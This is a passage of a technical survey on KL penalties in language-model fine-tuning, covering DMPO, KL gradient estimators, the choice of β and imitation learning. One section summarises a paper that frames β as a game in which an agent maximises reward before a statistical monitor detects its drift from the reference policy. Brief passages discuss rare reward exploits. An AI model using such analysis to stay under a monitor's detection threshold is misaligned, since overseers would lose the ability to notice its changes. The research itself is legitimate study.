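The soft value of a partial response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's ways of completing it, and it can be far from the ordinary value. If the reference would finish one partial answer correctly with probability 0.01 and another with probability 0.5, their soft values at β = 0.1 are 0.54 and 0.93. The optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the token leading to the better one by about 50. Using the ordinary values, 0.01 and 0.5, in the exponent would multiply the odds by 134. The soft values are closer together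 because the optimum also improves the later tokens, which makes up for much of the weaker answer's disadvantage.

### What a suboptimal policy loses

The loss identity for whole responses extends to sequences. For any policy π,

[J(π*) − βK_avg(π*)] − [J(π) − βK_avg(π)] = β Σ_s d_π(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s))

To prove it, solve the formula for π* for the reward:

r(s, a) = β log [ π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ] + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

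Average both sides over μ_π. The value terms behave like a shaping potential with its sign reversed, so by the flow constraints they add up to (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)], whatever the policy. Subtracting π's penalty turns log(π*/π_ref) into −log(π/π*), and so

J(π) − βK_avg(π) = (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)] − β Σ_s d_π(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s))

With π = π*, the last term is zero, so the term before it is the best achievable score. Subtracting gives the identity.

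In the running example, the on-task action KL between the reference and the optimum is 0.00546, and the reference is on task 50.3% of the time. The identity gives a loss of 50 × 0.503 × 0.00546 = 0.137, which matches the difference 0.640 − 0.503 in the table.

The average is over the states that the evaluated policy visits. Averaging over the optimum's states instead would give 0.213 in this example. In general, a policy could match the optimum perfectly on text that the optimum generated and still have a large loss because of what it does after its own mistakes. The identity also concerns only the reward used in training, so a small loss doesn't show whether that reward was right.

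### Updates that start from the latest policy

Many training algorithms apply the penalty to each update, with the latest policy as the reference. Neu and colleagues show that if we keep the old policy's visits fixed, as trust-region policy optimisation does, the exact update is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp( A_old(s, a)/β )

This update has the same form as the optimum above, but it uses the old policy's ordinary advantage instead of soft values, so computing it doesn't require knowing the optimum. Neu and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges to the best unpenalised policy, whereas Schulman and colleagues had claimed only that the return never falls. The convergence proof assumes exact advantages in every state, which are not available for large models.

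Neu and colleagues also tested several methods in a small grid world where a modest reward lay on the way to a much larger one. The method with a fixed reference and a fixed penalty never found the best path. Some methods that updated the reference found it at intermediate penalty strengths. In fine-tuning with a flawed reward, though, a fixed reference is meant to limit how far training can go.

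### Penalising the change in visits

Now replace K_avg with the occupancy KL. Its derivative with respect to μ(s, a) is log(μ/μ_ref) + 1, so setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

μ*(s, a) ∝ μ_ref(s, a) exp( [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − V(s) ] / β )

The V(s) are again the multipliers for the flow constraints, though their values differ from the soft values above. They adjust the weights until visits to each state match arrivals. To find them, we can minimise

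(1 − γ) Σ_s ρ(s)V(s) + β log Σ_{s,a} μ_ref(s, a) exp( [ r + γPV − V ] / β )

where the square bracket abbreviates the one above. This function is convex in V, so standard numerical methods work.

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) introduced this approach in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, though they limited the occupancy KL instead of penalising it and used long-run average reward instead of discounting. They measured the KL relative to the observed data, so the formula could use experience from an unknown policy. For large problems, they wrote V as a weighted sum of features. The visits then have to balance only on average for each feature, so the solution is approximate.

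Their method learned faster than two policy-gradient methods on three small problems. In simulated table tennis, where it learned which stroke to choose, results depended heavily on the starting policy. When the starting policy had a success rate of about 24%, the method could settle prematurely at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59%.

### The shortcut without value terms

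It is tempting to drop the value terms and write

μ*(s, a) ∝ μ_ref(s, a) exp( r(s, a)/β )

This shortcut would be correct if the agent could choose any distribution over state-action pairs. But suppose the environment flips a fair coin and the agent receives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At β = 1, the shortcut gives heads a weight of e and tails a weight of 1, so heads should come up 73% of the time, but no policy can change the coin's odds. In the correct formula, the value of the heads state is 1 higher than that of the tails state, which cancels the difference in reward and leaves the coin fair.

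The running example shows a different failure. With an occupancy penalty at β = 1, the exponents are:

| | Shortcut | With value terms |
|---|---|---|
| On task, stays | 1 | 0.99 |
| On task, leaves | 1 | 0 |
| Off task | 0 | 0 |

The correct optimum leaves the task with probability 0.0037 and is on task 73.0% of the time. The shortcut gives a similar on-task visitation, 73.3%, but the policy recovered from it is the reference policy, which is on task only 50.3% of the time. This happens because staying and leaving both earn 1 on the step itself, so the shortcut gives them the same exponent, which cancels when we divide by the state total.

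The same mistake affects the Bayesian reading when the environment is random. Conditioning whole transcripts on high reward also conditions on good luck. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with reward 0.55 or a gamble with reward 1 or 0, each equally likely, and the reference policy picks each option half the time. At β = 0.2, the best policy under an action-KL penalty gambles 44% of the time, because the gamble's average reward is slightly lower. If we reweight whole transcripts by exp(r/β), 83% of the weight falls on gambles, nearly all of it on winning ones. Fine-tuning an agent on transcripts that pass the rejection rule would teach it this preference for gambling.

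Diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise in steps, have a related problem because they don't control the noise they start from. Anil and colleagues explain that penalising the KL over the whole sequence of steps can therefore bias the distribution of finished images away from the intended one, which is called initial value function bias. Their remedy is to apply rejection sampling to finished images and train on those that remain. This works for images because developers can favour some starting noise over other noise when they select images, whereas an agent can't choose its environment's random outcomes.

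### Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method, DMPO, on the shortcut. DMPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO solves the whole-response formula for the reward, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). It then assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and only the policy's probabilities remain.

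Shi and colleagues argue that this cancellation fails over several turns, because each state has its own normaliser. The derivation of DMPO gets round this in four steps:

1. Replace the action KL with the occupancy KL.
2. Use the shortcut for the optimum, so that a single constant Z serves every state.
3. Compare the two trajectories' discounted rewards after dividing each by the sum of its discount weights. The constant log Z then cancels even if the trajectories have different lengths.
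4. Replace each ratio of occupancy measures with the product of the action-probability ratios up to that turn, since the environment's probabilities cancel.

The result looks like the DPO loss, except that the log ratio at turn t, counting from zero, has the weight

φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

for a trajectory of T turns. Early turns count more. As γ approaches 1, the weights become (T − t)/T, as in the occupancy KL with equal weight on every position. With γ = 0.5, the fifth turn of ten already has a weight of only 0.06.

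Step 4 is exact if the state is the full transcript. The error is in step 2, and it doesn't require randomness. A two-step task with equal weight on both steps shows this. Only the second step earns a reward, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference policy. At β = 1, the shortcut puts 65% of visits on the second step, but the correct share is 50% because every run visits each step once.

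DMPO's loss can still be correct, because the missing value terms may cancel. In a deterministic environment, they telescope to the value of the starting state, which both trajectories share. If all trajectories also have the same number of turns, DMPO's loss is identical to the one the correct formula gives.

When the lengths differ, step 3 multiplies the starting value by different factors, so it no longer cancels. At γ = 0.9, for example, the factor is 0.24 for five turns and 0.15 for ten. When the environment's replies are random, each turn also adds a luck term, which is the value of the state the environment produced minus the value expected before the reply.

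Step 1 may also have been unnecessary. In a deterministic environment, the soft values in the action-KL formula telescope too, so the state-dependent normalisers that motivated DMPO cancel for trajectories of any length. The luck terms remain under either penalty.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that the environment's transitions may make the shortcut's optimum unreachable for an arbitrary reward. They describe DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases. They also say that no loss function can rigorously optimise the objective in changing multi-turn environments. That is too pessimistic if it means the optimum can't be reached, because both optima above exist in random environments. But finding them requires state values, which a loss based only on pairs of trajectories doesn't estimate.

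### How well DMPO worked

Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three simulated tasks: online shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores described in text (ALFWorld). The preferred trajectories came from experts. In one setting, the rejected trajectories were noisy ones with repeated actions or meaningless words. The average rewards were:

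| Task | Llama-2, DPO | Llama-2, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but by at most 0.025, and the largest difference, 0.041, was in a comparison where it did worse.

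They removed the noisy trajectories and compared DMPO on Llama-2 with ETO, which repeatedly collects new trajectories and trains on them with DPO. DMPO scored 0.701 against 0.698 on WebShop, 0.724 against 0.685 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and 0.617 against 0.611 on new ones. It also beat supervised fine-tuning on the expert trajectories, which scored 0.631, 0.568 and 0.560 respectively.

These gains are weak evidence for penalising occupancy. The final loss contains only action probabilities on stored trajectories, and the experiments didn't measure which states the trained agents visited. Unlike DPO, DMPO gives later turns less weight and normalises for length, and either change could help with noisy data. A smaller γ, which gives later turns almost no weight, worked better with noisy data, and a larger γ worked better with clean data. DPO's performance also fell quickly as the noisy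 trajectories got longer, while DMPO's was much steadier. These results fit the simpler explanation that the ends of bad trajectories contain little worth learning from.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises a similar doubt about DPO itself. DPO's derivation assumes that training can reach any policy, and DPO's equivalence to KL-regularised training can fail when the policy is constrained. DPO often works well anyway, but the paper concludes that the equivalence can't fully explain its success. The constraints that DMPO's derivation leaves out come from the environment, so a more expressive model wouldn't remove them.

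### Methods that keep the values or cancel them

In the same year, Lang and colleagues instead developed multi-turn algorithms that keep the action KL and estimate Q-values that include future penalties, so the average over random replies is part of what the model learns. For small problems with a separate entry for each state, they prove that one version converges to the optimal policy for its learned reward. They tested the approach on dialogues in which a teacher model guides a student model through a topic, and it clearly outperformed single-turn training. Unlike DPO and DMPO, it requires new conversations and value estimates.

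For text generation without random replies, the values can cancel exactly. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, start from the update that multiplies the old policy's probabilities by exp(A_old/β). The normaliser in each state looks hard to compute, but because the old policy's advantages average to zero, its logarithm equals KL(π_old ‖ π_new) in that state. Each token's advantage is the change in value from one prefix to the next, so the advantages along a response add up to the final reward R minus the prompt's value. Summing over tokens gives

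Σ_t { log [ π_new(y_t | s_t)/π_old(y_t | s_t) ] + KL(π_old(· | s_t) ‖ π_new(· | s_t)) } = (R − V_old(x))/β

Only the prompt's value remains, which can be estimated by averaging the rewards of several sampled responses. Song and colleagues prove that, for all text the old policy can produce, minimising the squared error in this equation has the same unique solution as the original update. Their derivation drops no constraint, unlike DMPO's.

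The loss they use in practice is an approximation that simplifies the gradient and replaces the KL over the whole vocabulary with one that distinguishes only the sampled token from all others. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on three years of the AIME, a US mathematics competition. The model's accuracy peaked at 50.5%, 11.0 percentage points above a version of GRPO, 4.1 above DPPO and 3.1 above CISPO, the closest competitor. These results support the practical loss but don't show how much of the gain comes from the exact derivation.

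The cancellation depends on the next state being certain once the model has chosen a token. Suppose an agent calls a tool that works half the time, and the task succeeds exactly when the tool works. If the agent had no better option, the call has an advantage of zero, but the value then changes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. The advantages no longer add up to the final reward minus the starting value, and applying the equation would attribute the tool's random success or failure to the agent's tokens.

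## How training computes the KL penalty

The best-policy formulas assume that training follows the exact gradient of the regularised objective. In practice, training estimates that gradient from sampled responses, and several common methods leave out the part that accounts for each token's effect on which contexts the model reaches next.

### The gradient of the whole-response KL

Let s_t be the context at position t, and let ℓ_t = log [π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t)] be the log ratio of the sampled token. The whole-response KL is the average of Σ_t ℓ_t over responses from π. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the log ratios and the probabilities of sampling each response. The change in the log ratios contributes nothing on average, because E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y ∇π(y), and probabilities always sum to one. This leaves

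∇KL = E_π[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) · Σ_u ℓ_u ]

The terms with u < t also average to zero, since the earlier log ratios are already fixed when the policy chooses token t. Therefore

∇KL = E_π[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) · (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) ]

The ℓ_t term is the gradient of the KL at token t with the visited contexts held fixed. The later log ratios appear because token t affects which contexts come next, and the two policies may differ more in some of those contexts than in others.

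If the trainer subtracts β Σ_t ℓ_t from the reward, it gets the penalty's whole gradient, because policy-gradient methods multiply each token's ∇log π by the rewards that follow it, which now include the later penalties. If the trainer instead adds a KL term for each token to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient can include only the ℓ_t part and omits each token's effect on later penalties, even when the KL at every token is exact. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out this omission in widely used open-source code.

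### A two-token example

Suppose the first token is A or B. After A, the second token is C or D. After B, the two policies agree.

| | Current policy | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of C after A | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The KL at the first token has a slope of log(0.4/0.5) − log(0.6/0.5) = −0.41 with respect to the probability of A. A per-token loss therefore raises that probability towards the reference's 0.5. But choosing A leads to a KL of 1.76 at the second token. The slope of the whole-response KL is −0.41 + 1.76 = +1.35, so the full gradient lowers the probability of A.

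If the second-token probabilities stay fixed, training on the per-token loss settles at 0.5 and raises the whole-response KL from 0.72 to 0.88. Training with the full gradient settles at 0.15 and lowers the KL to 0.53.

If all the probabilities can change and there is no reward, both methods end at the reference policy. With a reward, they end at different policies. Suppose AC earns 1, AD earns 0, every response that starts with B earns 0.6, and β is 0.228. Under both methods, the policy learns to choose C after A 90% of the time. Starting with A then earns 0.9 on average but incurs a later KL penalty of 0.4, so it is worth 0.5, slightly less than B. The optimal policy therefore chooses A 39% of the time. The per-token loss leaves out the later penalty when it evaluates the first choice, so A is worth 0.9 and the policy chooses it 79% of the time.

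### Three estimators

An exact KL at one token requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so many systems estimate it from the sampled token alone. John Schulman popularised three estimators in a blog post:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

The average of k1 is the KL by definition, although k1 is negative for some tokens. k3 is never negative. Its average is also the KL, because e^(−ℓ) = π_ref/π averages to 1 under π. k2 is never negative either, but its average only approximates the KL.

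An estimator of the KL penalty can have an unbiased value but a biased gradient. In the running example, the agent leaves its task with probability 0.02, and the reference policy does so with probability 0.01. The table gives each estimator's average value in the on-task state and the slope of the penalty with respect to the probability of leaving. It covers only this decision, so it includes no later log ratios.

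| | Average value | Slope when added to the loss | Slope when subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.703 |
| k2 | 0.0049 | 0.703 | 0.240 |
| k3 | 0.0039 | 0.510 | 0.193 |
| True KL | 0.0039 | 0.703 | 0.703 |

In the loss, **k1** contributes noise but no penalty on average, because its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero. k1 gives the correct gradient when it is included in the reward instead.

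**k2** gives the wrong value for the KL but the right gradient when used in the loss, since differentiating ℓ²/2 gives ℓ∇log π. For a whole response, the gradient includes the later log ratios if the trainer sums the log ratios before squaring, as in ½(Σ_t ℓ_t)², but not if it squares each one first, as in Σ_t ½ℓ_t².

**k3 in the loss** gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Tang and Munos note that this leads to a different optimum, with probabilities proportional to π_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes them sum to one. The difference can be very large when the reward has a rare exploit. Suppose the policy makes a single choice, the reference picks the exploit with probability one in a million, the exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 0.1. The intended optimum uses the exploit 2.2% of the time, while the forward-KL optimum uses it 90% of the time. The forward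 KL averages over what the reference does, so it hardly penalises a policy for making something rare common. Actual training might never sample the exploit, but if it did, the penalty would do little to stop the policy from using it more often.

**k3 in the reward** can push the policy away from the reference. Because k3 is never negative, it penalises a token whether it has become too common or too rare. Suppose the agent leaves with probability 0.005, half the reference's rate. The penalty should encourage leaving, but k3 lowers the reward whenever the agent leaves, which makes leaving rarer still.

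The two k3 slopes in the table add up to the full gradient, 0.703. In on-policy training, placing any unbiased estimator in both the reward and the loss recovers the full gradient, including the contribution from later tokens if the reward includes the sum of their penalties.

The estimators also differ in sampling noise. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the KL between two versions of GPT-2, one of them fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimate was noisier because the fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been much more likely before fine-tuning, which made the ratio π_ref/π very large.

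Their alternative computes the exact KL at each context along a sampled response, which lowered the standard deviation to 0.11. This adds little computation because the model already calculates probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Their gradient estimator also includes the effect on later contexts. They trained 18 models with it and 18 with the ordinary sampled gradient. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

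### What changes in real training

Tang and Munos found that the choice of gradient mattered little when the policy stayed close to the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, with β as low as 0.001. Using k3 in the loss gave similar rewards to the correct token-level gradient at the same KL, while using k1 in the loss required more KL to reach the same reward.

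The choice of gradient mattered much more when the policies started far apart. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL on the smaller model's own responses. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient did better, and the whole-response gradient did best, especially with variance reduction. This is direct evidence that the later log ratios can matter in practice, though the task had no reward to trade off against the KL.

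Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions with a reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on-policy on the MATH dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1:

| Estimator and position | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best final accuracy of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β |
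| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by the following average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, using k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using it in the loss alone, as the theory predicts. Using k3 in both did best on the science tests, while using k1 in the reward did best on mathematics.

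These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the later tokens. Moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward restores the later log ratios, but it also changes the direction of the KL. Shah and colleagues didn't test k2 in the loss, which would separate the two changes. They also compared methods at equal β, which need not mean equal KL, and found that accuracy fell as β rose. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in how strongly the methods restrain the policy. Their measurements of entropy and forward KL didn't explain the gap.

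They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on number puzzles, using responses from policies several updates old. Training was unstable without a KL penalty but stable at β = 0.005 with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. All four methods have biased gradients here because the responses don't come from the current policy.

### What published recipes do

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained on human feedback, used k1, and DeepSeekMath used k3 in 2024, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, which made it common in reasoning research to put k3 in the loss.

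GRPO samples tokens from a slightly older policy π_old, but its KL term has no importance ratio to correct for this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the omission and proposed multiplying the k3 estimate for each token by w = π/π_old. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) describes the same correction.

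The correction works even when the two policies are the same. Then w equals 1, but its gradient isn't zero. By the product rule,

∇(w · k3) = w · [k3 + 1 − e^(−ℓ)] ∇log π = w · ℓ · ∇log π

The exponentials cancel, leaving the right gradient for that token. DeepSeek says it made the change because the original k3 becomes unstable when the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference does. For a token with probability 0.0001 under the policy and 0.01 under the reference, the original k3 multiplies ∇log π by −99, while the corrected version multiplies it by −4.6w.

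DeepSeek calls this an unbiased KL estimate, and it is unbiased for the KL at each token in a given context. But it leaves out the later log ratios and doesn't correct for how often the current policy would reach that context. In the two-token example, using it would still raise the probability of A.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. It applies the penalty to whole responses, where the exponential in k3 becomes unstable. In a comparison on Sudoku, k2 also did better.

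Other recipes weaken or drop the penalty. DeepSeek varies its strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Shah and colleagues write that DAPO, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models, omits the penalty to allow more exploration and to save the memory the reference model would use. Their own test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code also gave the best results without a penalty. In all these cases a program can check the answers, so they are weak evidence about training on a learned reward model.

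Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a newer one, so that the model can move far from where it started. Their full method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competitions, but it also changed the clipping rule, so the gain can't be attributed to the KL correction alone.

### Choosing the coefficient

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore requires a β ten times larger to keep the same optimum, which makes values from different papers hard to compare. Developers usually choose β by trial and error. Some systems adjust it during training to reach a target KL, which developers then have to choose.

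*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives β from a game. An agent deploys a fine-tuned policy and collects its reward for every response. A monitor reads the responses and stops the deployment once a statistical test shows that they don't come from the reference policy. The test's probability of a false alarm must be at most α.

When α is small, the best test needs about log(1/α)/KL responses to detect the change, where KL is the whole-response KL averaged over prompts. At α = 0.05 and a KL of 0.01, that is about 300 responses. The agent's total reward is therefore roughly

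log(1/α) · E[r]/KL

The best policy maximises the ratio of expected reward to KL. Let β* be the largest achievable ratio. Every policy then satisfies E[r] − β* KL ≤ 0, with equality for the best policy, which therefore also solves the ordinary KL-regularised problem with coefficient β*.

To find β*, Harris and colleagues train a policy at a trial value of β and check the sign of E[r] − β KL. A positive sign means β is too low, and a negative sign means it is too high. Each check halves the remaining range but requires a full training run. The proof also assumes that each run finds the exact optimum for its β, but a run with k3 in the loss would not find it even with perfect optimisation.

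The game makes sense only if the reference has a negative average reward. Otherwise the agent could deploy the reference and collect reward forever without detection. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's average reward plus a hand-set margin c from the reward.

This margin largely takes over the role of β. Suppose rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimum at coefficient β then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Maximising reward per unit of KL, after subtracting c, gives

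β* = σ²/(2c), with a gain of 2c and a KL of 2c²/σ²

In this case, choosing the margin means choosing how much reward to gain. Doubling c halves β* and quadruples the KL. The margin may still be easier to set than β, because it has a concrete meaning as the smallest improvement that justifies training.

The experiments used one prompt, "Once upon a time", and rewarded longer responses. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, the method selected policies near the point where further increases in length began to reduce coherence much more, as judged by another model. With the same number of runs, a search over evenly spaced values of log β sometimes found no policies in this region on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.2-1B, the search found similar policies, but someone still had to choose among them.

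The chosen policy is not necessarily hard to detect. A monitor that had trained its own version of the policy detected the modified Qwen model after 1.08 responses on average, and the Llama model after 4.4 to 6.6, depending on the margin. The criterion also assumes that the training reward is the agent's real goal, so it sets an efficient penalty for moving away from the reference but does not test whether a higher reward is better.

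## Imitation by copying actions and by matching visitation

In imitation learning, the learner sees demonstrations from an expert policy π_E but no reward. It should earn about as much as the expert under the unspecified reward. It can copy the expert's action in each state, or try to visit each state-action pair as often as the expert does.

### Why copying errors compound

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning on demonstrations to fit the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy picks a wrong action, averaged over those states.

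Suppose the expert in the running example never leaves the task, and an episode lasts T steps with no discounting. The clone leaves with probability ε per step. Because the expert was never off task, the demonstrations contain nothing about what to do there, so suppose the clone never returns. It is then on task at step t with probability (1 − ε)^(t−1), and its total reward falls short of the expert's by

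T − Σ_{t=1}^{T} (1 − ε)^(t−1) = T − (1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε ≈ εT²/2

The approximation holds while εT is small. With ε = 0.001:

| Episode length | Reward lost |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 18.6 |
| 400 | 70.2 |

Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Ross and Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it as a loss of at most T²ε when each step costs between 0 and 1. The proof is short for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state. The chance that the clone has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of its mistake probabilities up to then, which is at most Tε. Once it has, each of the T steps can cost at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert.

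### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects the missing data. The learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all labels gathered so far. In early rounds the expert can take over some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

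The guarantee follows from the performance difference lemma, with the expert as the old policy. The learner's loss is the sum of the expert's disadvantages for the learner's actions, averaged over the states that the learner visits. If the learner errs on a fraction ε of its own steps, and one wrong action reduces the return by at most u when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most uTε.

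The benefit of training on the learner's own states depends on u. Suppose an off-task agent can try to return, and each attempt works half the time. The expert knows how to return but never demonstrates it, because it never leaves the task. After a departure, the expert would lose two steps on average, so u = 2. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, a learner trained on its own states loses at most 2, while the clone that never returns loses 368. If no agent can return, u is close to T and the bound is again about T²ε.

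The ε in DAgger's guarantee may also be larger than the cloned policy's, since one policy has to fit a wider range of states. In tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

### From the worst-case reward to a classifier

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduces GAIL, a method that can be used when the expert isn't available to answer questions. The learner has only recorded demonstrations from the expert, but it can experiment in the environment. GAIL trains the learner to match the expert's occupancy measure.

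It can be derived from the worst-case reward gap. Choose the policy whose shortfall is smallest under the least favourable reward, with a penalty ψ(r) that limits which rewards count:

min over π, max over r: Σ μ_E(s, a) r(s, a) − Σ μ_π(s, a) r(s, a) − ψ(r)

Here μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. Limiting r to values between 0 and 1 would make the inner maximum the total variation, and limiting it to weighted features would give Abbeel and Ng's method. Ho and Ermon allow any positive reward and choose

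ψ(r) = Σ μ_E(s, a) [ r(s, a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s, a))) ]

The expert's reward now cancels. Writing D(s, a) = e^(−r(s, a)), which lies between 0 and 1, leaves

max over D: Σ μ_π(s, a) log D(s, a) + Σ μ_E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))

This is the objective of a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Setting the derivative to zero gives D = μ_π/(μ_π + μ_E). With m as the average of the two occupancy measures, the maximum is

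KL(μ_π ‖ m) + KL(μ_E ‖ m) − 2 log 2

The two KL divergences add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal. Unlike the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when one policy visits a state–action pair that the other never visits.

In the running example, suppose the expert leaves the task with probability 0.01 and the learner with probability 0.02. The best classifier gives D = 0.40 for staying on task and 0.57 for the other two pairs, so the learner's reward, −log D, is 0.92 for staying and 0.56 otherwise. As the learner leaves less often, the two rewards get closer. Once the learner's visitation matches the expert's, D is ½ everywhere and the reward is log 2 for every pair.

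Ho and Ermon reach this objective from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. They prove that inferring a reward and then training on it amounts to matching occupancy measures, and that the penalty ψ on the reward determines how the mismatch is measured. Without a penalty, the learner would have to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is a bad target when data is limited, because the learner could never visit a state-action pair missing from the demonstrations.

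In practice, GAIL alternates between updating a neural-network classifier and updating the policy by a trust-region step, using rewards from the classifier. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid robot, it equalled the expert with every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, a robot-arm task. GAIL needed about as many trials in the environment as training the expert from the true reward.

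### Does matching need fewer demonstrations?

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare the two approaches in the discounted setting. Their bound on the loss in total discounted reward grows with 1/(1 − γ)² for cloning but only with 1/(1 − γ) for GAIL. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives explicit constants. For normalised returns and rewards between 0 and 1, they are

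cloning: √(ε/2)/(1 − γ), GAIL: √(2ε)

For cloning, ε is the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the clone's, averaged over the states the expert visits. For GAIL, ε is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001 in both cases, the bound is 0.71 for cloning and 0.014 for GAIL.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of matching. The occupancy KL is at most the average action KL divided by 1 − γ, so Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound for cloning, √(ε/(2(1 − γ))), or 0.07. The remaining gap exists partly because the two values of ε measure different things. A policy with an action KL of 0.0001 can have an occupancy KL of 0.01, so setting the occupancy divergence to 0.0001 assumes a much better imitator. Xu and colleagues say that their result doesn't mean GAIL is better overall.

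A fairer test fixes the number of demonstrations, n, and measures how much reward each method loses. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) do this in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* for environments with S states and episodes of T steps. Up to constants, cloning a deterministic expert loses at most ST²/n, and no method can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during n episodes of its own. In a state missing from its data, the learner does not know what the expert would do or where each action leads, and a wrong guess can lose it the reward for the rest of the episode.

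The limit changes if the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. A method that copies the expert in states it has seen, and matches visitation elsewhere, then loses at most about ST^1.5/n. Matching therefore has an advantage, which comes from knowing the environment. GAIL acquires some of that knowledge through its many trials.

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that, on the example Ross and Bagnell used for the T²ε bound, cloning does as well as the expert after one demonstration. The example shows how much reward a clone can lose at a given mistake rate, but not how high that rate will be.

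### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

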